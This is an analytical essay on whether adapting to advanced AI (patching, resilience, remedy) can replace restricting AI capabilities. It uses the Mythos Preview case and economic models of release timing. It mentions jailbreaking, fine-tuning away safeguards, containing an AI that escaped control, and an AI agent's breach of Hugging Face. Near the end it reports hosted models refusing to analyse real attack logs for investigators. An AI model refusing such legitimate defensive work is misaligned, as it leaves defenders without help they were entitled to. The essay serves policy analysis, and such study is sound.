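# Whether adapting to advanced AI can replace restricting it

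## Restricting a capability and adapting to it

Many of the skills that make an artificial intelligence (AI) system useful can also do harm. One way to limit the harm is to restrict the capability, by limiting what developers build, who can use it, or how much access they get. Another is to adapt to the capability, by taking its development and spread as given and reducing the harm expected from it. The distinction comes from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from building flood defences. People disagree about whether good defences make restrictions unnecessary, whether they only allow somewhat looser restrictions, or whether defences and restrictions each work better with the other in place.

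In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic judged that attackers with the same capability could do severe damage.

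Anthropic restricted the model by keeping it off general sale. It gave access for defensive work to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It has since loosened the restriction. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company admitted about 150 more organisations in June. In October it opened three tiers of access for which security professionals can apply.

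Adaptation, in this case, means finding software flaws, writing repairs and installing them, so that such a model is less dangerous when it eventually becomes widely available. This work can go quickly. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* credits the model with 271 extra fixes in the April release of the Firefox browser, more than 20 times the usual monthly number. Progress looks slower in a count by the security vendor VulnCheck. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, only 217 of them marked "fixed". That cannot be a full count of repairs, since Firefox alone exceeds it, but Anthropic itself had named checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck in June. Repairs also protect users only once they are installed. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes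 a flaw in the Linux kernel, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that the kernel's developers fixed in mid-October. Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October.

### From development to impact

In 2024, Jamie Bernardi and co-authors proposed a way of sorting such measures, which they revised in 2025. Bernardi explains it for general readers in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. It divides the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates an AI capability, the capability diffuses (spreads to other users), someone uses it harmfully, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has a wider impact.

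Their running example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email tailored to one victim. Suppose a new model can largely automate this. Restriction works on the first two steps of the chain, where a developer can change what the model can do or control who gets it and on what terms. Adaptation works on the remaining steps and assumes the model is already in circulation.

Bernardi and his co-authors divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, for example through visible police enforcement of laws against the fraud, or through better detection of offenders. Defence keeps a harmful use from causing the initial harm, here the theft of someone's login details. Better spam filters do this, as do campaigns that make people warier of the emails they receive. Remedy limits the further harm once the thief has the details. For example, insurance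 or a compensation scheme can return some of the money.

A measure's category depends on the step at which it takes effect, regardless of when someone does the work. Patching a software flaw in April counts as defence even if the first attack comes in December. Avoidance is the category readers are most likely to confuse with restriction, because both can take the form of a law. In his comparison with road safety, Bernardi counts speed limits as adaptation because they govern how people drive, not how fast the car can go.

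The following table applies the chain to an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure. The examples of adaptation come from Bernardi and his co-authors.

| Step | Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Restriction | Train the model to refuse requests for attack code |
| Diffusion | Restriction | Give access only to selected defenders |
| Use | Avoidance | Prosecute attackers across borders; detect intruders early |
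| Initial harm | Defence | Find and patch flaws; share warnings between networks |
| Impact | Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the power grid; compensation |

The chain also covers unintended harms. If institutions hand increasingly serious decisions to AI systems because the systems seem efficient, a government could ban automation in certain roles (avoidance), require human review of each decision (defence), or remove a system that has made bad decisions (remedy).

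### Hosted and open-weight models

How long a restriction can last depends a good deal on how a developer releases its model. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests over the internet. The provider can refuse requests, watch for abuse, correct a fault for all users at once, or close an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machine and change them.

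Nobody can undo an open-weight release, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Websites that distribute models can take a copy down, which is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that some users do this by accident, because small and seemingly harmless changes can weaken a model's safety training without anyone noticing.

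Open weights also have considerable benefits. Researchers can inspect the model directly, organisations can keep sensitive data on site, and developers can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can run it without depending on a provider. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for the very largest models, the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and altering these models takes so much computing power and expertise.

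The provider of a hosted model can therefore tighten or loosen its limits as defences change. Once a model's weights are public, the provider permanently loses this option, and protection against that model has to come almost entirely from adaptation. Theft of a hosted model's weights would have much the same effect, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

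### Why restriction may not be enough

Bernardi and his co-authors give three reasons for adding adaptation to restriction, and the Mythos case bears on all of them.

Limits on a capability become harder to enforce as the cost of building it falls. Computing power gets cheaper, and developers need less of it to reach a given level of performance, so smaller groups in more countries can build what only a few companies could build before. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in its own programme seeming urgent. Even so, a limit kept by one developer can hold back a capability only until another developer catches up.

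Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out, and users have bypassed those on hosted models with carefully constructed prompts, a practice called jailbreaking. This was a large part of Anthropic's difficulty. It wrote in June that general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse of the model's cyber skills, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had.

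The remaining reason is that limits block good uses along with bad ones. People search for a flaw in much the same way whether they mean to repair it or exploit it. When its programme had about 200 members, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. This reason seems worth treating separately because it counts against tight limits themselves, while falling costs and failing safeguards count only against relying on limits alone.

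Bernardi and his co-authors call adaptation a complement to restriction, meaning that society should do both. They worry that readers will take their case for adaptation as a case for less restriction, and write that successful adaptation should not free developers to make risky deployment decisions. They do not offer a model of how the two interact, and their arguments suggest different answers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents resilience as a backup plan for when safeguards fail. A backup matters most where the main protection is weak, so by this reasoning stronger restriction would reduce the need for adaptation. But they also recommend releasing models in stages to give society time to adapt, in which case restriction helps adaptation succeed.

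### Three claims about how they relate

Much of the argument over AI release turns on three claims that are easy to run together, although they need different evidence.

The boldest claim about adaptation is that it can replace restriction, meaning that society can let a capability spread freely if its defences are good enough. A single grave harm without an adequate defence would disprove this as a general rule, but it could still be true of a particular harm, such as phishing.

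A more modest claim is that limits are necessary but adaptation allows them to be looser. Tse and colleagues take a position of this kind. They treat society's resilience as one of four considerations in setting thresholds for open-weight release, along with the model's capabilities, the likely attackers and the context in which people will use the model. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has released open models.

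Another claim is that restriction and adaptation make each other more effective. This does not directly determine how strict the limits should be. Özcan and her co-authors lean towards this view when they argue that preparedness should reinforce the governance of AI models and never replace it.

Restriction and adaptation can make each other more effective, and adaptation can later justify loosening the restriction. Suppose a developer withholds a flaw-finding model for six months. If nobody patches anything in that time, the delay mostly postpones the attacks. If defenders start patching only once everyone has the model, they are racing attackers who have the same tool. But if defenders have patched most of the vulnerable machines by the end of the six months, a seventh month of delay would prevent little, and the developer can reasonably open up access.

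The two beliefs would conflict if someone applied them to the same limit and the same harm at the same moment. At any given point, more defence either raises or lowers the harm that a slightly tighter limit would prevent. Economists use roughly this test to tell complements from substitutes. The example doesn't support the claim that adaptation can replace restriction, because the defenders needed their six months.

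### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to successively larger groups, often starting with trusted testers or defenders. Project Glasswing is an example that is hard to classify, because it restricts access largely to help people adapt. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair software before other people had similar models. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, calls this kind of interval an adaptation buffer.

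Staged release is a restriction by the definitions above, because it changes who has the capability at a given time, but Bernardi and his co-authors list it among their recommendations for adapting to AI. The choice of label can affect the argument. An advocate of limits can cite the Firefox repairs as a success for withholding a model, while an advocate of adaptation can cite the same repairs as a success for defensive work. It is more informative to ask how many of those repairs the defenders would have made in time if everyone had received the model in April, which would help show what withholding the model and defensive work each contributed.

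Staged release also differs from nonproliferation, which aims to keep a capability from spreading, usually indefinitely. A developer that releases in stages expects the capability to spread and tries to influence when. It may also release slowly so that it can watch how a small group uses the model and correct faults before more people get access.

### Society's capacity to adapt

Bernardi and his co-authors use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting, which involves identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and measuring whether they work. Bengio and colleagues define it by how well the systems that a society depends on can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". Their example of resisting a cyberattack is a second login check. An organisation that has divided its network into sections can absorb an attack by isolating the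 infected part, and one that keeps backups offline can recover without paying a ransom. Bengio and colleagues use "adapt" to mean changing the system so that the next shock does less damage, for instance by reporting incidents so that other organisations can learn from them. Bernardi and his co-authors define adaptation more broadly, and their framework would include all of these measures.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) contrasts coping, which preserves a system as it was, with adaptation, which may require the system to change. A hospital that restores its old software from a backup after a cyberattack has coped, but the software may still have the flaw that let the attacker in.

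In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues found current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harms from AI, and many of the report's examples come from emergencies that did not involve AI. Results may also differ between countries, languages and income groups. This gap in the evidence is serious for anyone who wants to relax a restriction because a defence exists, since in most areas nobody has yet measured how much harm the defence prevents.

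The incentives to close the gap are weak. The benefits of resilience spread across society, so each company or agency has reason to spend too little on it, and AI developers bear only part of the losses when their systems cause harm. Governments still have to decide how much developers should pay towards resilience.

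## When two protections substitute for each other and when they complement each other

Suppose that more restriction of a dangerous AI capability and more adaptation to it each reduce the expected harm. The two are substitutes if, with more adaptation, slightly tighter restriction would prevent less harm, and complements if it would prevent more.

The cross-derivative ∂²L/∂r∂a measures how the effect of restriction on the loss changes as adaptation increases. The two protections are substitutes if it is positive and complements if it is negative. Restriction reduces the loss, so a positive cross-derivative means that restriction reduces it by less as adaptation increases. The relationship is symmetric, so if better defences make a limit less valuable, a tighter limit also makes those defences less valuable. The sign can change as r and a change. The test also holds behaviour fixed, so it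 doesn't account for developers responding to one another's releases or protected people taking more risks.

### Multiplying attacks by damage

In the simplest model, the expected loss is the probability of an attack (or the expected number of attacks) times the damage per attack, so L = p(r)D(a). Restriction (r) lowers p and adaptation (a) lowers D. The cross-derivative, p′(r)D′(a), is positive because both factors are negative, so the two protections are substitutes.

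Suppose a capability leads to 10 attacks a year that each do 10 units of damage, for a total of 100. A restriction that halves the number of attacks prevents 50 units of damage. If better defences have already halved the damage from each attack, the total before restriction is only 50, and the same restriction prevents 25. The defences have therefore halved the value of restriction. Percentages can hide this, because restriction removes half of the remaining damage in both cases.

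Two protections can be substitutes and still both be worth buying. Suppose the damage to society is 100 with no protection, 50 with either restriction or adaptation, and 25 with both. If each protection costs 20, society's total cost is 70 with one and 65 with both, so it should buy both. If each costs 30, the total is 80 with one and 85 with both, so it should buy only one. In this model, restriction becomes worthless only if adaptation removes all the damage.

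People often call two protections complements when they mean only that society should use both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes resilience as complementing technical safeguards by adding a further layer of defence. Suppose two such layers fail independently and each stops 90 out of 100 attacks on its own. Adding the second layer to the first stops only 9 more. In the economic sense these layers are substitutes, because each adds less protection when the other is already in place.

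Climate economists have had to distinguish the same two meanings. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, accept that it will usually be best both to cut emissions and to adapt. The two are complements in the technical sense only if society should do more of both when emission cuts become cheaper. Ingham and colleagues found that they are generally substitutes, but can be complements in the special case where the cost of adapting depends on how much society cuts emissions.

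Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013), in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their model, the best plan for meeting a climate target begins with early emission cuts and moves to heavy spending on adaptation a few decades later. Being able to adapt makes the target cheaper to meet but does not justify postponing the cuts, so they call the two complements. The presence of both in a plan is not enough to show that they are complements in the stricter sense. But the result does show that delaying emission cuts can be a mistake even if adaptation will provide much of the protection later.

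### Prevention and insurance

The economic study of these choices goes back to *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972). The paper distinguishes self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller, and compares both with insurance bought on the market. For a society, restricting an AI capability is a kind of self-protection. Adaptation includes both self-protection and self-insurance, since policing can reduce the number of attacks and backups can reduce the damage from each one.

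*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) sets out the standard model of prevention. A person with wealth w faces a possible loss ℓ, whose probability p(e) falls as they spend more on prevention, e. They choose e to maximise p(e)u(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e))u(w − e), where u is the value they place on a given level of wealth. The benefit of a little more prevention is the fall in probability multiplied by the gap in value between the good outcome and the bad one. Anything that narrows this gap makes prevention less valuable. Backups narrow it by reducing ℓ, and insurance narrows it by paying out after a loss.

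The price of insurance can also encourage the buyer to reduce the risk. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) summarises Ehrlich and Becker as finding that market insurance and self-insurance tend to be substitutes, while market insurance and self-protection can be either substitutes or complements. Suppose a company has a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 and buys full cover at the fair price of 10. It could halve the chance of the loss by spending 3. If the insurer can see this, the premium falls to 5 and the company is 2 better off. If the insurer can't see it, the premium stays at 10 and the company has no reason to spend the 3.

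In that second situation, Ehrlich and Becker expected insurance usually to discourage self-protection, according to a passage quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist. This is moral hazard, in which a party takes more risk because others will bear part of the loss. Ehrlich and Yong Yin, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, thought it rather unlikely that typical health insurers would reward individual prevention, because they base premiums on the whole community. A fund to compensate victims of AI misuse would have the same problem if every developer paid the same amount whatever it released, since the fund would give none of them a reason to be careful.

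Some kinds of adaptation, like restriction, affect the probability of an attack, so the product p(r)D(a) doesn't describe their combined effect. Peter notes that two such efforts may be substitutes or complements. In a common simplification, the probability depends on total effort with diminishing returns, which makes them substitutes. That would fit a case where a developer's screening of users and a police investigation catch mostly the same people. But if the police can trace an offender only because of the developer's identity checks, the checks make the police work more effective, and the two are complements.

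### Costs and budgets

Restriction and adaptation can also affect each other's cost, which Chong's model takes into account. When prevention and recovery compete for the same IT staff and budget, more of one makes the other more expensive to expand. When a single security upgrade provides information and equipment that both can use, more of one makes the other cheaper. If these savings are large enough, they outweigh the substitution that comes from multiplying probability by damage, and it makes sense to increase both together.

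In Chong's model, whether prevention and loss reduction substitute for or complement each other also depends on how the decision maker measures risk. One common measure, Value-at-Risk, is the level of loss that has only a small, chosen probability of being exceeded. Someone who minimises it never needs to use both protections together, because once the probability of a disaster is below the chosen threshold, the disaster's size no longer affects the measure. Tail Value-at-Risk averages over the worst outcomes, so it still depends on the disaster's size, and minimising it can mean using both. This seems a good reason to be wary of any AI policy whose only test is whether the probability of catastrophe is below some figure, since making the catastrophe smaller does not help to meet that test.

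In an emergency, adaptation can lead society to use more restriction. Containing an AI system that has escaped human control might mean shutting down critical infrastructure, which would do harm of its own. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that resilience to a shutdown makes decision makers more likely to order one when they need to. Backup power in a hospital, for example, may do nothing to stop the AI system, but it reduces the harm a shutdown would do.

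Very large protections can compete even when they address unrelated dangers. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two disasters, each of which will halve future consumption unless society averts it. Society would give up at most 40 percent of its present and future consumption to avert one disaster, and at most 60 percent to avert both. After giving up 40 percent to avert the first, it would give up at most a third of the remainder to avert the second. If each costs 35 percent to avert, society should avert only one, although either project looks worthwhile on its own.

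Averting one disaster makes the future richer, so preventing a further loss matters less. Paying to avert the first disaster also makes any further sacrifice more painful. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with three disasters, the best choice is to avert the two lesser ones, even though averting the third would be the most attractive single project. They apply this reasoning to projects that are large compared with the economy, or small but very numerous. It has little bearing on whether to patch a web browser, but it could matter for a society deciding whether to forgo most of the benefits of advanced AI and also rebuild its defences against pandemics.

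### Overload

Many defences work less well when more attacks arrive. An emergency team that can deal with a few incidents may be useless when incidents arrive faster than it can clear them. Multiplying the number of attacks by the damage from each wrongly assumes that a defence works equally well however many attacks there are.

With the same 10 attacks, each causing 10 units of damage, a response system might stop all the damage from 5 attacks but collapse when it faces 10. Alone, it would prevent no damage, while a restriction that cuts the attacks to 5 would prevent 50 units. Together they would prevent all 100, because the system can handle the remaining 5 attacks. The two are complements because the response system doubles the value of the restriction.

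The result depends on the system's size. If society enlarges it until it can handle all 10 attacks, it saves 100 on its own and the restriction saves nothing more, so the same kind of defence can completely replace the restriction. Evidence that a restriction helped a small, overstretched team therefore doesn't show that it would help a larger one. Software maintainers may be overstretched now, given the backlog in checking and patching the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

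*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a more elaborate version, a model of a contest between defenders and attackers who use AI agents. Attackers' capability grows at the rate μe^(−θP) − δ, where μ is the growth rate without prevention or decay, and δ is the rate at which capability decays if attackers don't maintain it. P is the stock of prevention, the weaknesses that defenders have removed or hardened, and θ measures how strongly prevention slows the attackers. Defenders can add to P only at a limited pace, while attackers open new weaknesses in proportion to their capability.

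This creates a feedback loop. If attackers open weaknesses faster than defenders can close them, P falls, which lets attackers' capability grow even faster. Prevention here is a form of adaptation. Restriction could enter the model by lowering μ. If it kept attackers below the point at which P starts to fall, the same defensive effort that would otherwise fail could succeed.

### Delay and patching

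The value of delaying a release depends partly on how the harm arrives. Suppose 100 systems share a flaw, and attackers will strike every exposed system in a single wave on the day a flaw-finding model comes out. Every three months, owners patch half of the systems that are still exposed. A six-month delay then protects 75 systems, because 50 are still exposed after three months and 25 after six. Neither the delay nor the patching would protect any systems alone, because without patching all 100 would stay exposed, and without the delay owners would have no time to patch.

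Over the six months as a whole, then, delay and patching are complements, but they can be substitutes for a single further month of delay. At this pace, the first month of delay saves about 21 systems and the seventh about 5. If owners patched twice as fast, the first month would save about 37 and the seventh only about 2. The number of exposed systems is 100e^(−qT), where q is the patching rate and T the length of the delay. Its cross-derivative with respect to q and T changes sign when qT = 1, which happens after about 4.3 months at the original pace. Faster patching therefore makes the early part of a delay more valuable and the later part less valuable.

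Now suppose attackers do harm indefinitely from release onward instead of striking once. Total losses across exposed systems start at 10 a month and shrink as owners patch, and later harm is discounted at 1 percent a month. A delay of T months then saves 10(1 − e^(−xT))/x, where x is the discount rate plus the patching rate. This saving is the total discounted harm that would have occurred during the delay. Faster patching raises x and lowers the saving, because it reduces the harm in each of those months.

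The following table gives the losses for a six-month delay.

| Patching | Loss if released now | Loss if released in six months | Saved by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 941.8 | 58.2 |
| Starts now, whatever the release date | 41.5 | 9.8 | 31.7 |
| Starts only on release | 41.5 | 39.1 | 2.4 |

Starting to patch now cuts the value of the delay from 58.2 to 31.7, so the two are substitutes. However, the delay then prevents a larger share of the loss, 76 percent instead of 6 percent. People could accurately cite the percentages to support a delay or the absolute amounts to oppose it, but the absolute amount is the relevant measure for deciding whether a delay's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

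In the last row, defenders start work only when the model is released, perhaps because they need it to find the flaws. A delay then only postpones the harm and saves 2.4. Giving those defenders the model at the start of the delay raises the delay's value to 31.7. So a delay is less valuable when defenders patch than when nobody ever does, but more valuable when defenders get early access than when patching has to wait for release. The second comparison is closer to the choice Anthropic faced with Mythos Preview, since owners of vulnerable software would have patched it eventually anyway.

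### Recovery and permanent harm

Recovery can't replace restriction for permanent harm. In the earlier example, 10 attacks do 10 units of harm each. If 4 of each 10 units are permanent, such as deaths, then perfect recovery from everything else still leaves 40 units of harm, and a restriction that halves the attacks would prevent 20 of them. Recovery and restriction are still substitutes here, because the restriction would prevent 50 units if there were no recovery. But more spending on recovery can't reduce the value of the restriction below 20.

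Restriction and adaptation can also be complements when permanent harm could occur before defences are ready. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of an irreversible disaster in the next few years, with a loss of 100, and restriction would lower that chance to 10 percent. If society avoids the disaster, it faces a later loss of 50, which a defence now under development would reduce to 10. Without the defence, restriction lowers the total expected loss from 70 to 55, a reduction of 15. With the defence, restriction lowers it from 46 to 19, a reduction of 27. The defence makes restriction more valuable because it improves the future that society would have if it avoided the disaster. If the defence also worked against the early disaster, this effect would weaken and could reverse.

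In a related argument from health economics, *Prevention and cure efforts both substitute and complement* (Hennessy, 2008) considers a person who can put effort into avoiding an illness and, once ill, into recovering from it. If cures are expensive, people have more reason to avoid falling ill, so prevention and cure are substitutes. If prevention is expensive, a cured person will probably fall ill again, which makes the cure worth less, so the two are complements. Using a model that follows a person over a lifetime, Hennessy finds merit in both arguments. He also finds that subsidising cures can make the illness more common, presumably because people then put less effort into avoiding it.

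The second argument also applies to repeated attacks. Rebuilding a city's computer network is a better investment if another attack is unlikely to destroy it next month, and restricting attackers' tools might help make such an attack unlikely.

### The decision to release

Cross-derivatives describe small changes in how strict a limit is, but a developer deciding whether to release a model at all has to compare total benefits with total harm. Suppose a release would bring benefits of 60 and an expected loss of 100. The developer should withhold the model. If adaptation halves the loss to 50, the release has a net benefit of 10. Adaptation can therefore justify a release even when withholding the model would still prevent a good deal of harm, in this case 50.

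This can happen with complements too. Suppose a limited release brings benefits of 40 and leads to 5 attacks, while a full release brings benefits of 70 and leads to 10 attacks. Each attack causes a loss of 10 unless a response system handles it. The next table shows benefits minus losses, excluding the cost of the response system.

| Response system | No release | Limited release | Full release |
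|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Copes with 5 attacks, collapses at 10 | 0 | 40 | −30 |
| Copes with 10 attacks | 0 | 40 | 70 |

Without a response system, the developer should release nothing. A system that can handle 5 attacks justifies a limited release, and in that sense adaptation has loosened the restriction. But it has also made the remaining limit more important, because moving from limited to full release now increases harm by 100 instead of 50. The limit becomes unnecessary only with the larger system.

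A developer will rarely know which row of the table applies. Suppose it is sure that the system can handle 5 attacks but unsure about 10. An irreversible full release then has a higher expected value than a limited one only if the chance of handling 10 is above 70 percent. If the developer hosts the model, it could accept a lower chance, because it could return to the limited release if the system began to fail.

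## Models of when to release an AI system to defenders and to everyone

People who find software flaws faced a version of this decision long before advanced AI. They can publish a flaw at once, which warns users but also shows attackers where to look. They can tell only the vendor and let it write a fix in its own time. Or they can tell the vendor and set a date for publishing the flaw.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a social planner who decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret and a vendor who then decides when to release a patch. Left to itself, the vendor releases the patch later than is best for society. The best policy is therefore to set a deadline between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy, so that the vendor has time to write a patch and a reason to release it quickly.

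For example, suppose users lose 2 a month while a flaw is secret and unpatched, and 10 a month while it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears half of these losses. It can write a patch in two months at a cost of 8, or in six months at a cost of 2. If the flaw stays secret, the vendor takes six months, and the total cost to society is 14. If someone publishes the flaw immediately, the vendor takes two months, but the total is 28. If publication is due after two months, the vendor also takes two months, and the total is 12.

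If the patch date is fixed, patching can replace secrecy, because keeping a flaw secret prevents no more harm once users have the patch. But a longer period of secrecy lets the vendor take longer to produce the patch. The case for a disclosure deadline assumes that the vendor responds to it. Similarly, if a developer withholds a flaw-finding AI model with no end date, the owners of vulnerable software may feel little pressure to repair it.

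Also, a deadline protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw first. In Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), releasing an update reveals the flaw it repairs, and some users don't install the update. Disclosure can then be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws, since they would probably attack even without disclosure. AI makes that search easier. The release date of a capable model may therefore matter more than the publication date of a particular flaw.

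### A race between patching and attack

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, apply the idea of a protected period to the release of an AI model. A laboratory has a new model and chooses one of three policies. Public release gives the model to defenders and attackers immediately. Defender-first access gives it to defenders immediately and to attackers after a set number of weeks. An embargo keeps both sides on the previous model for the whole 48-week period.

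Defenders and attackers then race over one or more software flaws. Each side attempts one step a week. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take another nine weeks to install it everywhere. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. The attacker can then strike every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Once the patch ships, an attacker who hasn't found the flaw can also discover it by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

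A better AI model raises the chance that a step succeeds in a given week. Nobody has measured these chances, so Landolt and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to simulate five security experts, who estimated them from benchmark results and developers' documents. The estimated weekly chance of writing a working exploit was 4 percent with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 26 percent with Mythos Preview. For writing a patch, the estimates were 9 and 31 percent.

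When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Welfare is negative because it counts damage and the cost of defensive work. One unit is the damage from exploiting a completely unpatched flaw for a week. If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers stay on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, welfare improves to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

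Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, not from better AI itself. They argue that equal access doesn't help defenders because defenders have more steps to complete, but the panel's estimates seem to matter at least as much. The average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. For a single flaw, a defender with GPT-4o ships a patch after about 35 weeks, while an attacker needs about 39 weeks to develop an exploit independently. With Mythos Preview, the defender needs about 10 weeks and the attacker about 7. The number of steps is the same in both cases, and the defender falls behind because the panel thought that AI had improved exploit writing more than patching. If the panel had seen more progress in patching, equal access might have helped defenders in the model.

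With two vulnerabilities, the best head start for defenders in the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or about 24 weeks. It improves welfare by 3.48 compared with public release, which is most of what defenders could gain from staying ahead. With one vulnerability, the best head start is 12 weeks.

These lengths depend on what each week of delay costs the laboratory. Landolt and colleagues had no data on this cost and chose a value from the range in which an intermediate delay is best. They report that some head start was best at every cost they examined, although its length varied. When they also varied the panel's estimates, a head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of trials, depending on which new model the laboratory was releasing. They based this variation on disagreement among five personas of a single language model, so it probably understates the real uncertainty.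 The results therefore support giving some head start more strongly than they support the specific length of 168 days.

It is harder to say whether delay and defence are substitutes or complements in this race. Landolt and colleagues compare cases where both sides have the old model, both have the new one, or only defenders have the new one. They don't include the case where only attackers have the new model, which is needed to tell whether keeping it from attackers is worth more when defenders have it. Still, the longer window for two flaws suggests that the later weeks of delay substitute for faster defence, since defenders with less work need less time.

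The benefit of the window depends entirely on the assumption that a laboratory can keep attackers one generation behind for as long as it chooses. This means assuming that attackers can't steal the model, build their own or switch to a competitor's.

### When restriction delays defenders more

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. A well-funded attacker may be able to steal a withheld model, train another one on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign release. A volunteer software maintainer often has none of these options. Commey calls the alternatives "substitutes", meaning equivalent AI models, not substitutes in the economic sense.

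Let s be the yearly rate at which sophisticated adversaries find an equivalent to an AI system while it remains restricted, and d the rate for defenders. If each rate is constant, the average waits are 1/s and 1/d years, so restriction delays defenders more than adversaries whenever s is greater than d. Commey's illustrative baseline has s = 0.95 and d = 0.70, which gives average delays of about 13 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders.

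A similar calculation shows who would gain more from immediate release. Without release, the chance that adversaries still lack an equivalent after t years is e^(−st), and the chance that defenders do is e^(−dt). At the baseline rates, these chances are 39 and 50 percent after one year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more to the defenders' expected capability, because they would be more likely to lack an equivalent without it.

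The model may not be equally useful to both sides, though. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find equivalents four times as fast as defenders (s = 2 and d = 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. Release then adds 0.68 units of expected capability to the adversaries after a year and 0.61 to the defenders. Restriction can also keep nearly all of the capability from opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find an equivalent, even when it barely slows a foreign intelligence agency.

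An incident in July 2026 shows how limits on access can hinder defenders. An autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. Investigators first asked commercial hosted models to analyse records of the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The investigators completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. Commey cautions that there was no controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much difference the refusals made.

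In Commey's model, how restriction and defence interact depends on which side the restriction slows. Commey assumes that harm grows at an increasing rate as the gap between attackers' and defenders' capabilities widens. Restricting adversaries therefore prevents less harm when defenders are better equipped, which makes the two measures substitutes. At the baseline values, keeping the AI system from sophisticated adversaries prevents 0.78 units of harm a year if defenders have no protection from it, but only 0.22 if all defenders are already using it.

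In practice, restricting a model also keeps it from defenders. Commey assumes that controlled access reaches 18 percent of the defensive capacity that an open release would reach. Under this assumption, more productive defenders strengthen the case for release in a second way, because restriction prevents more defensive work. This second effect would largely disappear if controlled access reached nearly all defenders at once.

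### The chance of a useful head start

Defender-first access is meant to avoid this problem, but selected defenders may take months to turn access into working protection. Commey calls a head start successful if defenders finish this work before the public release and before adversaries find an equivalent system.

Let m be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s the rate at which adversaries find an equivalent, and T the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish around time t is proportional to me^(−mt), and the chance that adversaries have found nothing by then is e^(−st). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives the chance of success:

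m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The rest of the formula reduces this chance to account for the window ending.

With slow defenders and fast adversaries (m = 0.5 and s = 4), a one-year window gives about a 0.11 chance of success. Extending it to two years adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, because adversaries have usually found an equivalent long before then. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise the chance to about 0.20. In Commey's baseline, where m = 2.5, s = 0.95 and T = 1.72, the chance is about 0.72. Most of this difference comes from defenders being five times as fast and adversaries about a quarter as fast, and little of it comes from the longer window.

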